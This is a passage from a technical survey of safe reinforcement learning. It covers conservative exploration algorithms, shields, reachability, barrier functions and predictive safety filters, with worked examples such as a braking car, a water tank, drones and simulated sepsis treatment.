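| 1, 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2.1 |
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 |

Of the candidates that pass, the one that explores most has a pessimistic value of 2.3. The next candidate, which also explores in step 2, has a value of 2.1 and fails. StepMix therefore chooses between the two at random in step 2, with probabilities that bring the pessimistic value to exactly 2.2. Here, each has probability 1/2. The learner thus follows the baseline in step 1, either the baseline or the optimistic policy in step 2, and the optimistic policy in step 3. As its estimates improve, it can switch to the optimistic policy earlier in the episode. If even the baseline's pessimistic value is below γ, StepMix runs the baseline to collect more data.

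The leading term of the regret over K episodes is √(H³SAK), the same as without the constraint. The constraint adds a term that doesn't grow with K, apart from logarithmic factors. This term is at least about 1 + Δ/κ times the lower bound of Yang and colleagues, where Δ is the baseline's gap and κ is the loss that the threshold permits, so it is near that bound only if Δ isn't much larger than κ. The difference may arise because the lower bound is for a less strict constraint, which limits only the total.

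A simpler version, EpsMix, tosses a coin before the episode and follows either the baseline or the optimistic policy throughout. In the example, it would choose the optimistic policy with probability 0.3, because 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 2.2. Its guarantee covers only the average over the coin toss, so a patient who draws the optimistic policy may receive a treatment worth 1.5. StepMix's coin toss also affects the pessimistic value, but only by 0.2 in the example.

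Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on random MDPs with 5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps. In ten trials per setting, both converged to the optimal policy without a violation, EpsMix slightly faster, while an unconstrained learner broke the limit in early episodes. In a smaller test, both algorithms also had lower regret than DOPE and OptPess-LP, two methods for general limits on total cost. If no baseline is available, the learner can extract one from records of an acceptable policy in use, and the guarantees still hold if the data set is large enough. The amount of data required grows as 1/κ², so a policy that only just clears the threshold requires a lot of data.

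### Joining exploration from several episodes

StepMix constrains a policy's average return over all the courses an episode might take. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the loss along the course an episode actually takes. At each step, the method calculates the gap V_b(s) − Q_b(s, a) from the performance difference lemma and adds it to a running total called the reward deficit. Negative gaps count as zero, so good decisions later in a treatment can't make up for earlier bad ones. With high probability, the deficit must not exceed a limit η at any step of any episode.

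Before each episode, the learner also updates the baseline to the policy with the best pessimistic value given all the data so far. Once the data show that a treatment works, the learner has to use it or something almost as good.

A learner that explores from the start of each episode until the deficit reaches η/2, then follows the baseline, would meet this rule but explore only the states that occur early in an episode. It might never learn what to do in later states, and its regret could grow in proportion to time.

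Xu and colleagues instead join exploration from several episodes into one. Suppose a treatment takes 20 decisions and the learner has to stop exploring after six, with the patient in a certain state. The learner follows the baseline for the rest of that treatment. With the next patient, it follows the baseline until that same state comes up, then resumes exploring where it left off. If the state doesn't come up, the learner waits for another patient. Once it has collected 20 exploratory decisions, it has the equivalent of one uninterrupted exploratory episode, and the usual regret analysis applies to these joined episodes.

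The regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for UCB-VI. Xu and colleagues call the constraint's effect on regret negligible because it is a constant factor, but this factor is proportional to H²√S/η and can be very large. For the sepsis task below, the part of the bound that the constraint adds is more than a million times UCB-VI's leading term, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a run of realistic length.

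### Sepsis and HIV

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Xu and colleagues used an existing simulator built from hospital records, with 750 patient states and 25 dose combinations. The learner started with 500 random past episodes and then treated 50,000 simulated patients, making 20 decisions for each.

Its regret levelled off at a similar rate to those of UCB-VI and the conservative version by Garcelon and colleagues, and came closer to theirs as η increased. It met the limit for most but not all patients, while the other two learners broke it far more often. The conservative UCB-VI did so because its constraint applies to the total over all patients, and the learner explores for a whole episode whenever its budget allows. A violation means that the learner's decisions had an expected cost above η, not necessarily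 that the patient was harmed.

The HIV simulator has six continuous variables, such as concentrations of cells and virus. Every five days for 1,000 days, the learner chooses which of two drugs to give, if any. Since a continuous state never recurs exactly, the learner resumes exploration when it reaches a state close enough to the one where it stopped. The theorems don't cover this change or the use of neural networks to estimate values. The comparison included conservative Q-learning and an ordinary Q-learner that sometimes acts at random. Conservative Q-learning always follows its pessimistic estimates, so it meets the limit by definition.

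| Method | Best return over 1,000 episodes (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| Joined exploration, η = 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Joined exploration, η = 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Joined exploration, η = 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Q-learning with random exploration | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The combined method had far fewer violations than ordinary Q-learning and about the same return. It's less clear that its exploration was worthwhile, because the smallest limit gave the best result, the middle limit did worse than conservative Q-learning, and most of the differences are within the margins of error.

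### Judging a policy without a model

All the methods with guarantees so far estimate a transition probability for every state and action, which is impossible when there are infinitely many states. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, evaluate a proposed policy directly from episodes that other policies produced. They use importance sampling, which gives more weight to episodes that the proposed policy would have been more likely to produce. If an old policy chose both actions in a two-action episode with probability 0.5 each, and the proposed policy would choose them with probability 0.8 each, the episode gets a weight of (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 2.56. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

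The algorithm, COPTIMIST, caps these weights and computes a confidence interval for the resulting average. It proposes the policy with the highest upper bound, then adds up the lower bounds of all policies so far and compares the total with the conservative constraint. Daoudi and colleagues prove that it meets the constraint with high probability and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

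The method works only if the policies are similar enough, because past episodes contain no evidence about actions that no earlier policy would have taken. Long episodes are also a problem, because the weight is a product over all the actions in the episode. With the probabilities above, a 300-step episode would have a weight of about 10⁶¹. A test with 300-step episodes, in which a car had to build up momentum to climb a hill, avoided this product by drawing the policy's parameters at random at the start of each episode. The weights then depended on the probabilities of the parameters instead of the probabilities of each action.

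COPTIMIST never violated the constraint in that test, but the test used a lenient α of 0.5, and Daoudi and colleagues capped the width of the confidence intervals because the theoretical intervals made the learner too cautious. On a small grid, where a model is easy to learn, conservative UCB-VI had lower regret than COPTIMIST.

For larger problems, they kept the test but replaced importance sampling with neural networks that estimate a policy's value. In two simulated robot tasks, they trained five networks and subtracted a multiple of the networks' disagreement from their average estimate. The learner was safe most of the time. They had to tighten the constraint artificially because the networks overestimated values, and they used a smaller multiple for one robot because it needed more exploration to learn. Both adjustments depend on the task and have no guarantee.

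### How much the assumptions rule out

CUCRL2's basic version and the algorithms of Yang and colleagues take the baseline's value as known, which is plausible for a company with years of records. If the records understate that value by 5 per cent, the learner's target becomes 0.9 × 0.95 of the baseline's true value, and the permitted loss rises from 10 per cent to as much as 14.5 per cent. An overstatement only makes the learner more cautious, provided rewards are never negative. COPTIMIST therefore uses an upper bound to set the requirement when the baseline's value is unknown. StepMix needs only the threshold γ. The learner of Xu and colleagues builds its own baseline, but after 500 random episodes this may be a poor policy, in which case staying close to it offers no protection.

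Garcelon and colleagues rule out dead ends by assuming ergodicity, which is harder to justify. Every policy must eventually get from any state to any other, whereas UCRL2 requires only that some policy does. CUCRL2 needs the stronger assumption because it must lower-bound the reward of the policies it has played, and a policy that can get stuck may lose an unlimited amount by starting in the wrong state. Even a warehouse that can always restock violates this assumption, because a policy that never orders leaves the shelves empty. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the inventory experiment. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration without restarts needs this assumption.

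Xu and colleagues also assume that any policy gets from any state to any other within half an episode on average. Their sepsis task can't satisfy this assumption, because half an episode is 10 steps and, under any policy, at least one of the 750 states comes up no more than once in 750 steps on average. The regret bound therefore doesn't apply to that task, although the proof that the learner respects η doesn't depend on this assumption.

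Conservative UCB-VI and StepMix do not need ergodicity because the environment restarts after each episode, so a dead end ruins at most one episode. Restarts are a fair model of a video game or of a company's revenue from separate customers. They also fit a clinic in the sense that each patient arrives in the same condition as the last one did, regardless of how the last one fared.

Xu and colleagues assume that no single action, in any state, lowers the expected return by more than η/2. Suppose the actions are doses, survival counts as 1, death counts as 0 and η is 0.1. The assumption then means that no dose lowers a patient's chance of survival by more than 5 percentage points. The algorithm needs this assumption because, before it explores, it checks only the deficit so far, not the proposed dose. Checking the dose would hardly work, because every untried dose would fail under a pessimistic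 estimate.

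## How can a safe continuation be guaranteed when the dynamics are known?

The recoverable set depends only on the dynamics and the limits, so a designer who knows both can compute it before training and admit only actions that keep the system inside it. The agent then doesn't need to discover which actions end in disaster. For a car with five speeds, the computation takes a few rounds of simple arithmetic. But a robot arm with seven joints has 14 continuous variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and nobody can tabulate all their combinations.

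Engineers use four main constructions, which differ in how much of the computation they do before the agent proposes an action.

### Shields from safety games

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat safety as a game. The agent chooses actions, the environment may respond with anything the model permits, and the agent loses if it ever enters a forbidden state. The states from which the agent can always avoid losing make up the winning region W, which is the recoverable set of a finite model. In state s, the shield allows the actions

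{a : every state that can follow s and a is in W}.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds to limit wear. The learner looks for the switching pattern that uses the least energy.

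The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the water level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also stops the learner from closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres. Whether the valve may switch also depends on how recently it last switched, so the game records that too. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second on an ordinary computer.

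The model contains only bounds on the flows. It has no probabilities and omits how much energy the heater uses, which the learner has to find out. Leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety can make a model much smaller. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that the backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game and that the best methods handle environments with billions of states.

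The guarantee holds only if the bounds are correct. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won once the environment does something the model rules out, so if the tank springs a leak and the shield observes a level the model doesn't allow, it permits every action from then on.

Cano and colleagues build shields for limits on acceleration and higher orders of change. These shields have to store past positions, and the number of possible histories grows quickly with each position stored. A grid of 65,000 positions, for example, has about 4 billion pairs of positions and 2 × 10¹⁹ sequences of four. The researchers' iterative method therefore solves the speed-limit problem first, discards every pair from which a violation is unavoidable, and builds longer histories only from the remaining pairs.

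### A safety value for every state

A shield sorts states into safe and unsafe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard method for continuous systems, also computes how much room each state has to spare. Let g(s) be a margin that is negative in forbidden states, such as the distance left before a wall. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from s onwards if the controller does its best and any disturbance does its worst. It satisfies

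V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of min over w of V(s′)},

where w is the disturbance and s′ the next state. The recoverable set consists of the states with V(s) ≥ 0, and the screen admits an action if V(s′) ≥ 0 for every possible disturbance. In continuous time, the formula turns into a partial differential equation of the type named after Hamilton and Jacobi.

For the car that needs v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop from speed v, the value is

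V = distance − v(v − 1)/2.

At speed 4 with 10 cells left, V is 4, because full braking would stop the car with 4 cells to spare. Holding the speed reduces V to 0, which is still safe. Accelerating reduces it to −5.

Most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to calculate V at every point of a grid. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values and six need a trillion. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. Once the values have been calculated, screening an action takes little computation because it only requires looking up the value of the next state.

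### Barrier functions

A control barrier function does without the grid. The designer supplies a formula b(s) that is at least 0 only in permitted states, and the screen requires every action to satisfy

b(s′) − b(s) ≥ −α(b(s)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. If b(s) is at least 0, then b(s′) is at least b(s) − α(b(s)), which is also at least 0, so the system can't leave the region where b ≥ 0. When an action fails the test, the screen searches for the closest one that passes. Schoellig and colleagues point out that in continuous time, for systems in which the control input enters linearly, this search is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

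The car's value function also works as a barrier function. Full braking leaves it unchanged, so at least one action always passes. With α(r) = r, the test allows exactly the actions that keep the car in the recoverable set. With α(r) = r/2, b can lose at most half its value at each step. At speed 4 with 10 cells left, b is 4 and has to stay at 2 or more. Holding the speed would reduce b to 0, so the car has to brake immediately. A slower-growing α makes the screen intervene earlier and more gently, but it also rules out some safe actions.

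Dalal and colleagues' safety layer limits the distance itself and can leave the car with no admissible action. With a barrier function, at least one admissible action must exist in every state where b ≥ 0, and the designer has to prove this for each system.

Schoellig and colleagues note that barrier functions are hard to find for nonlinear systems and usually cover only part of the recoverable set. For example, b = distance − v(v + 1)/2 is also a valid barrier function for the car, but at speed 4 it requires a distance of 10 cells when 6 are enough.

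### Planning a way out at every step

A predictive safety filter leaves most of the work until run time. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, start from a small terminal set S, in which a simple controller can keep the system safe. Near a wall, S could contain the states in which the car has stopped. When the learner proposes an input u_L, the filter looks for a plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that solves this problem:

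- minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖
- subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), starting from the present state x₀
- with every x_i and u_i within its limits
- and x_N in S.

The filter executes only u₀ and plans again at the next step. If some plan that begins with the learner's proposal u_L ends in the terminal set, then u₀ equals u_L and the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, the filter executes the input closest to u_L that begins such a plan.

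Suppose the car is at speed 4 with 10 cells left and the filter plans five steps ahead. If the learner proposes speed 5, no plan can stop the car in time. The closest safe alternative is speed 4, followed by 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the filter executes speed 4.

With a horizon of four steps, the only plan that ends with the car at rest is 3, 2, 1, 0, so the filter makes the car brake immediately. A shorter horizon makes this filter more cautious, but it makes a plain n-step check, which has no terminal set, let more dead ends through.

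The filter is recursively feasible if the model is exact and the terminal set is invariant, which means that the terminal controller never leaves it and never breaks a limit there. To prove this, suppose that the filter has found a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} that leads through the states x₁, x₂, … to x_N in S. It executes u₀. Because the model is exact, the system moves to x₁. Now take the plan

u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, u_S,

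where u_S is the terminal controller's input at x_N. The first N − 1 inputs lead through the same states as before and end at x_N, so they break no limit. The last input keeps the system in S. The shifted plan therefore satisfies every constraint of the new problem, so the problem has at least one solution. By induction, a solution at the first step guarantees one at every later step.

For the car, the plan 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 becomes 3, 2, 1, 0, 0. The learner's next proposal can't affect whether this new plan satisfies the constraints, since it appears only in the quantity to minimise and not in them.

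Wabersich and Zeilinger make a weaker assumption. Their terminal controller must keep the system within the limits forever but may let it leave the terminal set, so the shifted plan may end outside that set and the problem may have no solution. Their algorithm then shortens the horizon by one at each step, which lets it follow the rest of the old plan, and switches to the terminal controller when the plan runs out.

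Model errors can break the guarantee. If the car slides one cell further than predicted while holding speed 4, it has 5 cells left but needs 6 to stop, so no safe plan exists. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) proposes a second planning problem that permits violations but penalizes them, so it always has a solution. Following that solution gradually brings the system back to states where the original filter works. This helps when a machine can briefly exceed a temperature limit, but not when a car has already hit the wall.

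### Comparing the four

| | In advance | At each step | States covered | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game shield | Winning region of a finite model | Look up the allowed actions | All recoverable states of the model | Number of states |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Value function on a grid | Look up the next state's value | All recoverable states, up to grid error | More than about six continuous variables |
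| Control barrier function | A formula b and a proof that it works | Solve a one-step problem | Usually only some recoverable states | Finding b |
| Predictive safety filter | A small terminal set and its controller | Solve an N-step planning problem | States from which N steps can reach the terminal set | Computing time |

A predictive filter suits systems with many variables, because it plans only from the current state. If the dynamics and the limits are linear, the planning problem is another quadratic program. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem is usually non-convex, and a solver may not finish before the next action is due. In that case, the filter can use the previous plan shifted by one step, which the proof above shows is still valid.

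Model predictive shielding is a faster variant, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as simulating a fixed backup policy instead of searching for the best plan. If the backup policy leads to safety from the state that the proposed action would produce, the action is allowed. If not, the backup policy takes over. However, this check also rejects some actions after which a different policy could still have reached safety.

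### When every action carries some risk

All four constructions can guard against every outcome the model permits, however unlikely. For a drone in gusty wind, that could rule out almost every useful flight. A designer may therefore accept a small risk, but limiting the risk of each step doesn't necessarily keep the risk of the whole run small.

Suppose a screen admits any action with at most a 1 per cent risk of a crash, and the agent takes that risk at every step. If the steps are independent, the chance of a crash is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, within 100 steps and 99.3 per cent within 500. To keep the total risk over 100 steps at 1 per cent, the screen would have to limit the risk to 0.01 per cent per step. That limit works even if the steps aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. But if only a few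 steps involve any danger, most of the 1 per cent goes unused.

A shield can instead assess risk over a sequence of future steps. Koenighofer and colleagues call an action safe if the safest possible behaviour after it has a probability of at most ε of leading to a violation within the next h steps. They limit the horizon because an event with a small, constant chance of happening at each step is certain to happen eventually.

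This rule still doesn't bound the total risk. In Koenighofer and colleagues' example, the limit is 10 per cent over four steps, and the agent can take a risky action once without exceeding it. The shield allows that action every time, because the agent could still meet the limit by behaving perfectly afterwards. But an agent that takes it at every step exceeds the limit. They accept this flaw because a shield that counted past risks would block actions even when those risks had done no harm, and would be hard to compute.

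The rule was tested on a simulated drone that delivers a package between buildings, with a 5 per cent chance at each step that the wind pushes it off course. The horizon was 20 steps. Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes during training. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around the buildings. With ε at 3 or 5 per cent, the drone flew between them, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with the strictest one.

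### Which shields bound the total risk?

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) examines what a shield would need to keep the total probability of failure below a limit. It starts with the δ-shield, a common design that blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor.

In one of their examples, the agent passes through three stages. The last stage has an unavoidable 10 per cent risk of failure. At each of the first two, the agent can either play safe or gamble at a 10 per cent risk. One gamble brings the total risk to 19 per cent, and two bring it to 27.1 per cent, so under a 20 per cent limit the agent may gamble once. A δ-shield can't allow just one gamble, whatever its factor, because the gamble raises the lowest achievable risk from 10 to 19 per cent at both stages. The shield therefore allows either both gambles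 or neither. A shield that lets the agent choose when to take its one gamble has to record whether the agent has already gambled.

Heck and colleagues prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield, even one with a perfect memory, can both guarantee the limit in every MDP and leave every safe policy unchanged. In a case like the one their proof uses, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a button that causes certain failure, and the limit is 50 per cent. An agent that would press the button in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room it is, but an agent that would press it in both fails every time.

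When an agent tries to press the button in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Blocking the button in either room interferes with an agent that meets the limit, but blocking neither lets through the agent that always fails. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because the shield can then block both buttons without interfering with any safe policy.

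A shield therefore has to assume something about the paths it doesn't see. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible on them. It keeps a running total of

P(path so far) × [Q_min(s, a) − V_min(s)],

where V_min(s) is the lowest achievable probability of failure from state s, and Q_min(s, a) is the lowest achievable after action a. It allows an action as long as the total stays within the limit minus the initial V_min. These are the gaps of the performance difference lemma, with failure in place of reward and the safest policy as the baseline. The lemma adds them up over every path the agent might take, whereas the shield counts only the path it observes. In the example, pressing either button adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is just within the limit. The shield allows both buttons, and the agent that presses both always fails.

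The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on unseen paths, so it always stays within the limit but blocks both buttons. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, it was no more permissive than a shield that tolerates no risk.

A better compromise is to allow one button and block the other. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any further policy without breaking the limit. They build towards such a shield from logs of an agent's choices. Their method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then adds the logged choices one at a time. After each addition, it computes the highest probability of failure that any permitted policy could reach, and it keeps the choice only if this probability is within the limit. The order of the log matters, because allowing one choice may raise the risk enough to rule out a more useful one later.

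The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it grew during an episode, an agent in the first room could have its button approved immediately, since that button alone is within the limit. An agent in the second room would have its button approved for the same reason, and the total risk would again be 100 per cent.

The table gives some results for agents that ignored safety. Each cell shows the probability of failure and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The δ-shield here blocks any action that raises the risk by more than a fixed amount.

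| Task and limit | Shield that tolerates no risk | δ-shield | Shield built from logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power management, 1% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79.2% |
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 20.2% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% |

The δ-shield tended to allow everything or almost nothing. The shield built from logs stayed within the limit each time, although in the power-management task it allowed only slightly more than the strictest shield. It usually needed about 40,000 construction steps to become nearly as permissive as it would get. The version that grows between episodes answered at least 700 queries a second, compared with more than 2,000 for the simplest shield, and no constructed shield used more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. All these guarantees assume that the designer knows the exact transition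 probabilities, a much stronger requirement than knowing the bounds on a water tank's flows.

### What a filter does to learning

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter doesn't have to limit how well an agent can eventually perform, though engineers have often assumed that it does. They treat the filter as part of the environment. If φ(s, a) is the action that the filter executes when the learner proposes a in state s, the learner faces an ordinary MDP in which the reward is r(s, φ(s, a)) and the next state depends on φ(s, a).

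The theorem requires a perfect filter, which uses the exact recoverable set and changes only proposed actions that could take the system out of it. The dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded.

The filter alters only unsafe actions, so any safe policy runs unchanged behind it. Whatever policy the learner adopts, the actions that reach the system form a safe policy. The best return behind the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy. If the learner's policy achieves a return within ε of the optimum behind the filter, the executed policy's return is within ε of the best safe policy's.

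A filter that is stricter than necessary, such as the car's more cautious barrier function, may block the best safe policy. The theorem also gives no guarantee about how long learning takes.

Oh and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated two-wheeled car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. Its tasks have more than 40 observation variables, far too many for a grid, so they couldn't build a perfect filter. Instead, they trained a neural network to estimate the safety value of each state, together with a fallback policy. One filter relied on the network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came to a safe stop.

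The filter that simulated each action had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The filter that relied on the network had some violations, but fewer than an unfiltered learner or Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method that limits expected cost.

In one task, the car earned more reward by driving fast around a circle close to a wall. The learner with the simulating filter improved fastest in this task and achieved the highest return, probably because it lost no time to crashes. In the other task, the car had to reach a goal, and the direct route often avoided the obstacles anyway, so the filter did little to speed up learning. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent generalise.

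### Learning from the proposed or the executed action

When a filter replaces an action, the learner has to decide which action to credit with the resulting reward. Suppose the car is at speed 4 with 10 cells left, the learner proposes to accelerate, and the shield holds the speed instead.

The learner could credit the outcome to its proposal, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem. Accelerating and holding the speed then get the same value. This is correct as long as the shield is in place, but it gives the learner no reason to stop proposing to accelerate.

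If the learner instead credits the executed action, as Koenighofer and colleagues recommend, its estimate for holding the speed would also be right without a shield. But its estimate for accelerating never changes. If that estimate started out high, the learner will keep proposing to accelerate in that state, and the shield's replacement rule will determine what the car does.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action, Alshiekh and colleagues update the learner on both the executed action and the rejected one. The executed action gets its actual reward, and the rejected action gets either the same reward or a penalty. A penalty teaches the learner to avoid an unsafe action without carrying it out, but the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place in either case.

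They also let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the shielded learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. The other shielded learners learned a worse one. Krasowski and colleagues, however, found that a small penalty helped, so the effect of penalties seems to depend on the task.

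Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions to stay fixed so that learning can converge. The learner also has to observe the information stored in the shield. If a learner controlling the water tank can't observe how long ago the valve last switched, the shield will sometimes allow and sometimes block the same action at the same water level, for no reason the learner can detect.

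A designer may also add a shield to an agent that trained without one. The agent's action values then don't account for the shield, so the agent may repeatedly head for a route that the shield blocks at the last moment. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* describes how such an agent can oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there.

The shield in that paper checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the agent's action values for nearby states, simulates what would happen with the shield correcting every unsafe action, and updates the copy. It then picks the action with the highest updated value, or occasionally a random one to explore. An ordinary shield still checks that action, so a poor simulation can reduce reward but not safety. In grid worlds, even a short look-ahead was sometimes enough to find the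 best path. The updated values are guaranteed to approach the best achievable ones only if the model is complete, the look-ahead covers every state the agent can reach, and the environment doesn't change.

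## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics are unknown?

All four constructions in the previous section start from a supplied model. Without one, no algorithm can guarantee both that the learner avoids fatal actions and that it finds highly rewarding ones. Suppose two environments are identical except for one action, which the learner has never tried. In the first environment the action earns a high reward for ever, and in the second it is fatal. Until the learner tries the action, it sees the same data in both, so the probability q that it ever tries it is also the same. The learner therefore dies with probability q in the second environment and misses the reward with probability 1 − q in the first. If the designer limits the risk of death to 1 per cent, the learner has at least a 99 per cent chance of missing the reward.

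*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from every error, through resets or ergodicity. Others measure regret only from the state the learner has reached. A learner that chose the wrong action then counts as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

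The alternative is to bring in knowledge from outside. What a method can guarantee then depends on what it brings.

### A way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible dynamics. They call exploration safe if the agent can probably get home whenever its operator recalls it. The recall comes at a random time T, after about 100 steps on average in their smaller experiments. An exploration policy has safety level p if there is a return policy such that

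P(the agent gets home | it explores until T, then follows the return policy) ≥ p.

The probability of returning accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics, and the agent must use a single return policy for all the dynamics it considers possible. Suppose a robot drops into a cave with two tunnels, one leading home and the other to a pit, and can't tell which is which. A way home certainly exists, but any return policy has only a 50 per cent chance of finding it.

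Planning with the average of the possible dynamics doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose a gate behind a robot either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of opening the gate, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. In reality, it has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck permanently.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given safety level is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as a robot's route home. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its three conditions to be true. The route has one stage for each clause, with three passages that are open only if the matching condition is true. If all combinations of true and false are equally likely under the robot's belief,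 it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

They therefore replace the constraint with a stricter one that a computer can check. It uses the average dynamics but adds a penalty for uncertainty to every action:

σ(s, a) = sum over s′ of E[min(0, P(s′|s, a) − P̄(s′|s, a))],

where P̄ is the average transition probability and the expectation is over the belief. For a gate that works with probability q, the penalty is −2q(1 − q) per attempt. If q is 0.8, that is −0.32, and the estimated chance v of getting home satisfies

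v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v,

which gives v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the estimate doubles the risk of getting stuck, from 20 to 40 per cent. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in one of their grid worlds. They prove that the corrected value never overstates the chance of return. With this correction, the agent can first compute the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that meets the constraint, and both are standard problems.

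In the grid worlds, every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. A standard explorer, which goes wherever it expects to see the most new squares, soon dropped into places it couldn't leave. The safe explorer put off one move because it hadn't found a way back, then made the move after seeing more of the map. On random grids it also uncovered more squares than the standard explorers, because it didn't get stuck.

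The same happened in a simulation of a rover on 2 square kilometres of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in the entropy (uncertainty) of its height map.

| Safety level | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
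| --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average dynamics without the penalty did just as badly, even at a nominal safety level of 0.98.

These safety levels are only as accurate as the belief about the terrain. They also apply to one plan at a time. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current square as its new home, so a level of 0.98 doesn't limit the risk of the whole trip to 2 per cent.

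### Growing a safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) relies on smoothness instead. It assumes that the agent knows where each move leads but not which states are safe. A state is safe if an unknown quantity, such as the firmness of the ground, is above a threshold there. This quantity is assumed to change no faster than a known rate between neighbouring states. The agent takes noisy measurements of it and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the quantity in unmeasured states and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

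Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a small set of states known to be safe. It adds a state only if the state is provably above the threshold, reachable in one step from the set, and connected back to the set by a path of safe states. Consider a rover on eight squares:

| A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | F | G | H |

The rover can move sideways along either row and drop from any upper square to the one below, but it can climb back up only by a ramp from G to C. Firmness must be at least 0 and changes by at most 1 per square. The initial set is A and B, where the lower bound on firmness is 1, so any square next to A or B has a firmness of at least 0.

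| Square | Firm enough? | Reachable in one step? | Safe way back? | Added? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E, F | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D, G, H | Not known | No | Not known | No |

A one-step check would let the rover drop to E or F, which are both firm. But the only way back up is through G, which may be soft.

Suppose the rover now drives to C and raises the lower bound there to 2. Every square within two steps of C is then firm enough, including G. That gives the rover a safe way back from E and F, so the set grows to include D, E, F and G. H is firm enough too, but it can't be added until the next round because it isn't next to any square that was in the set.

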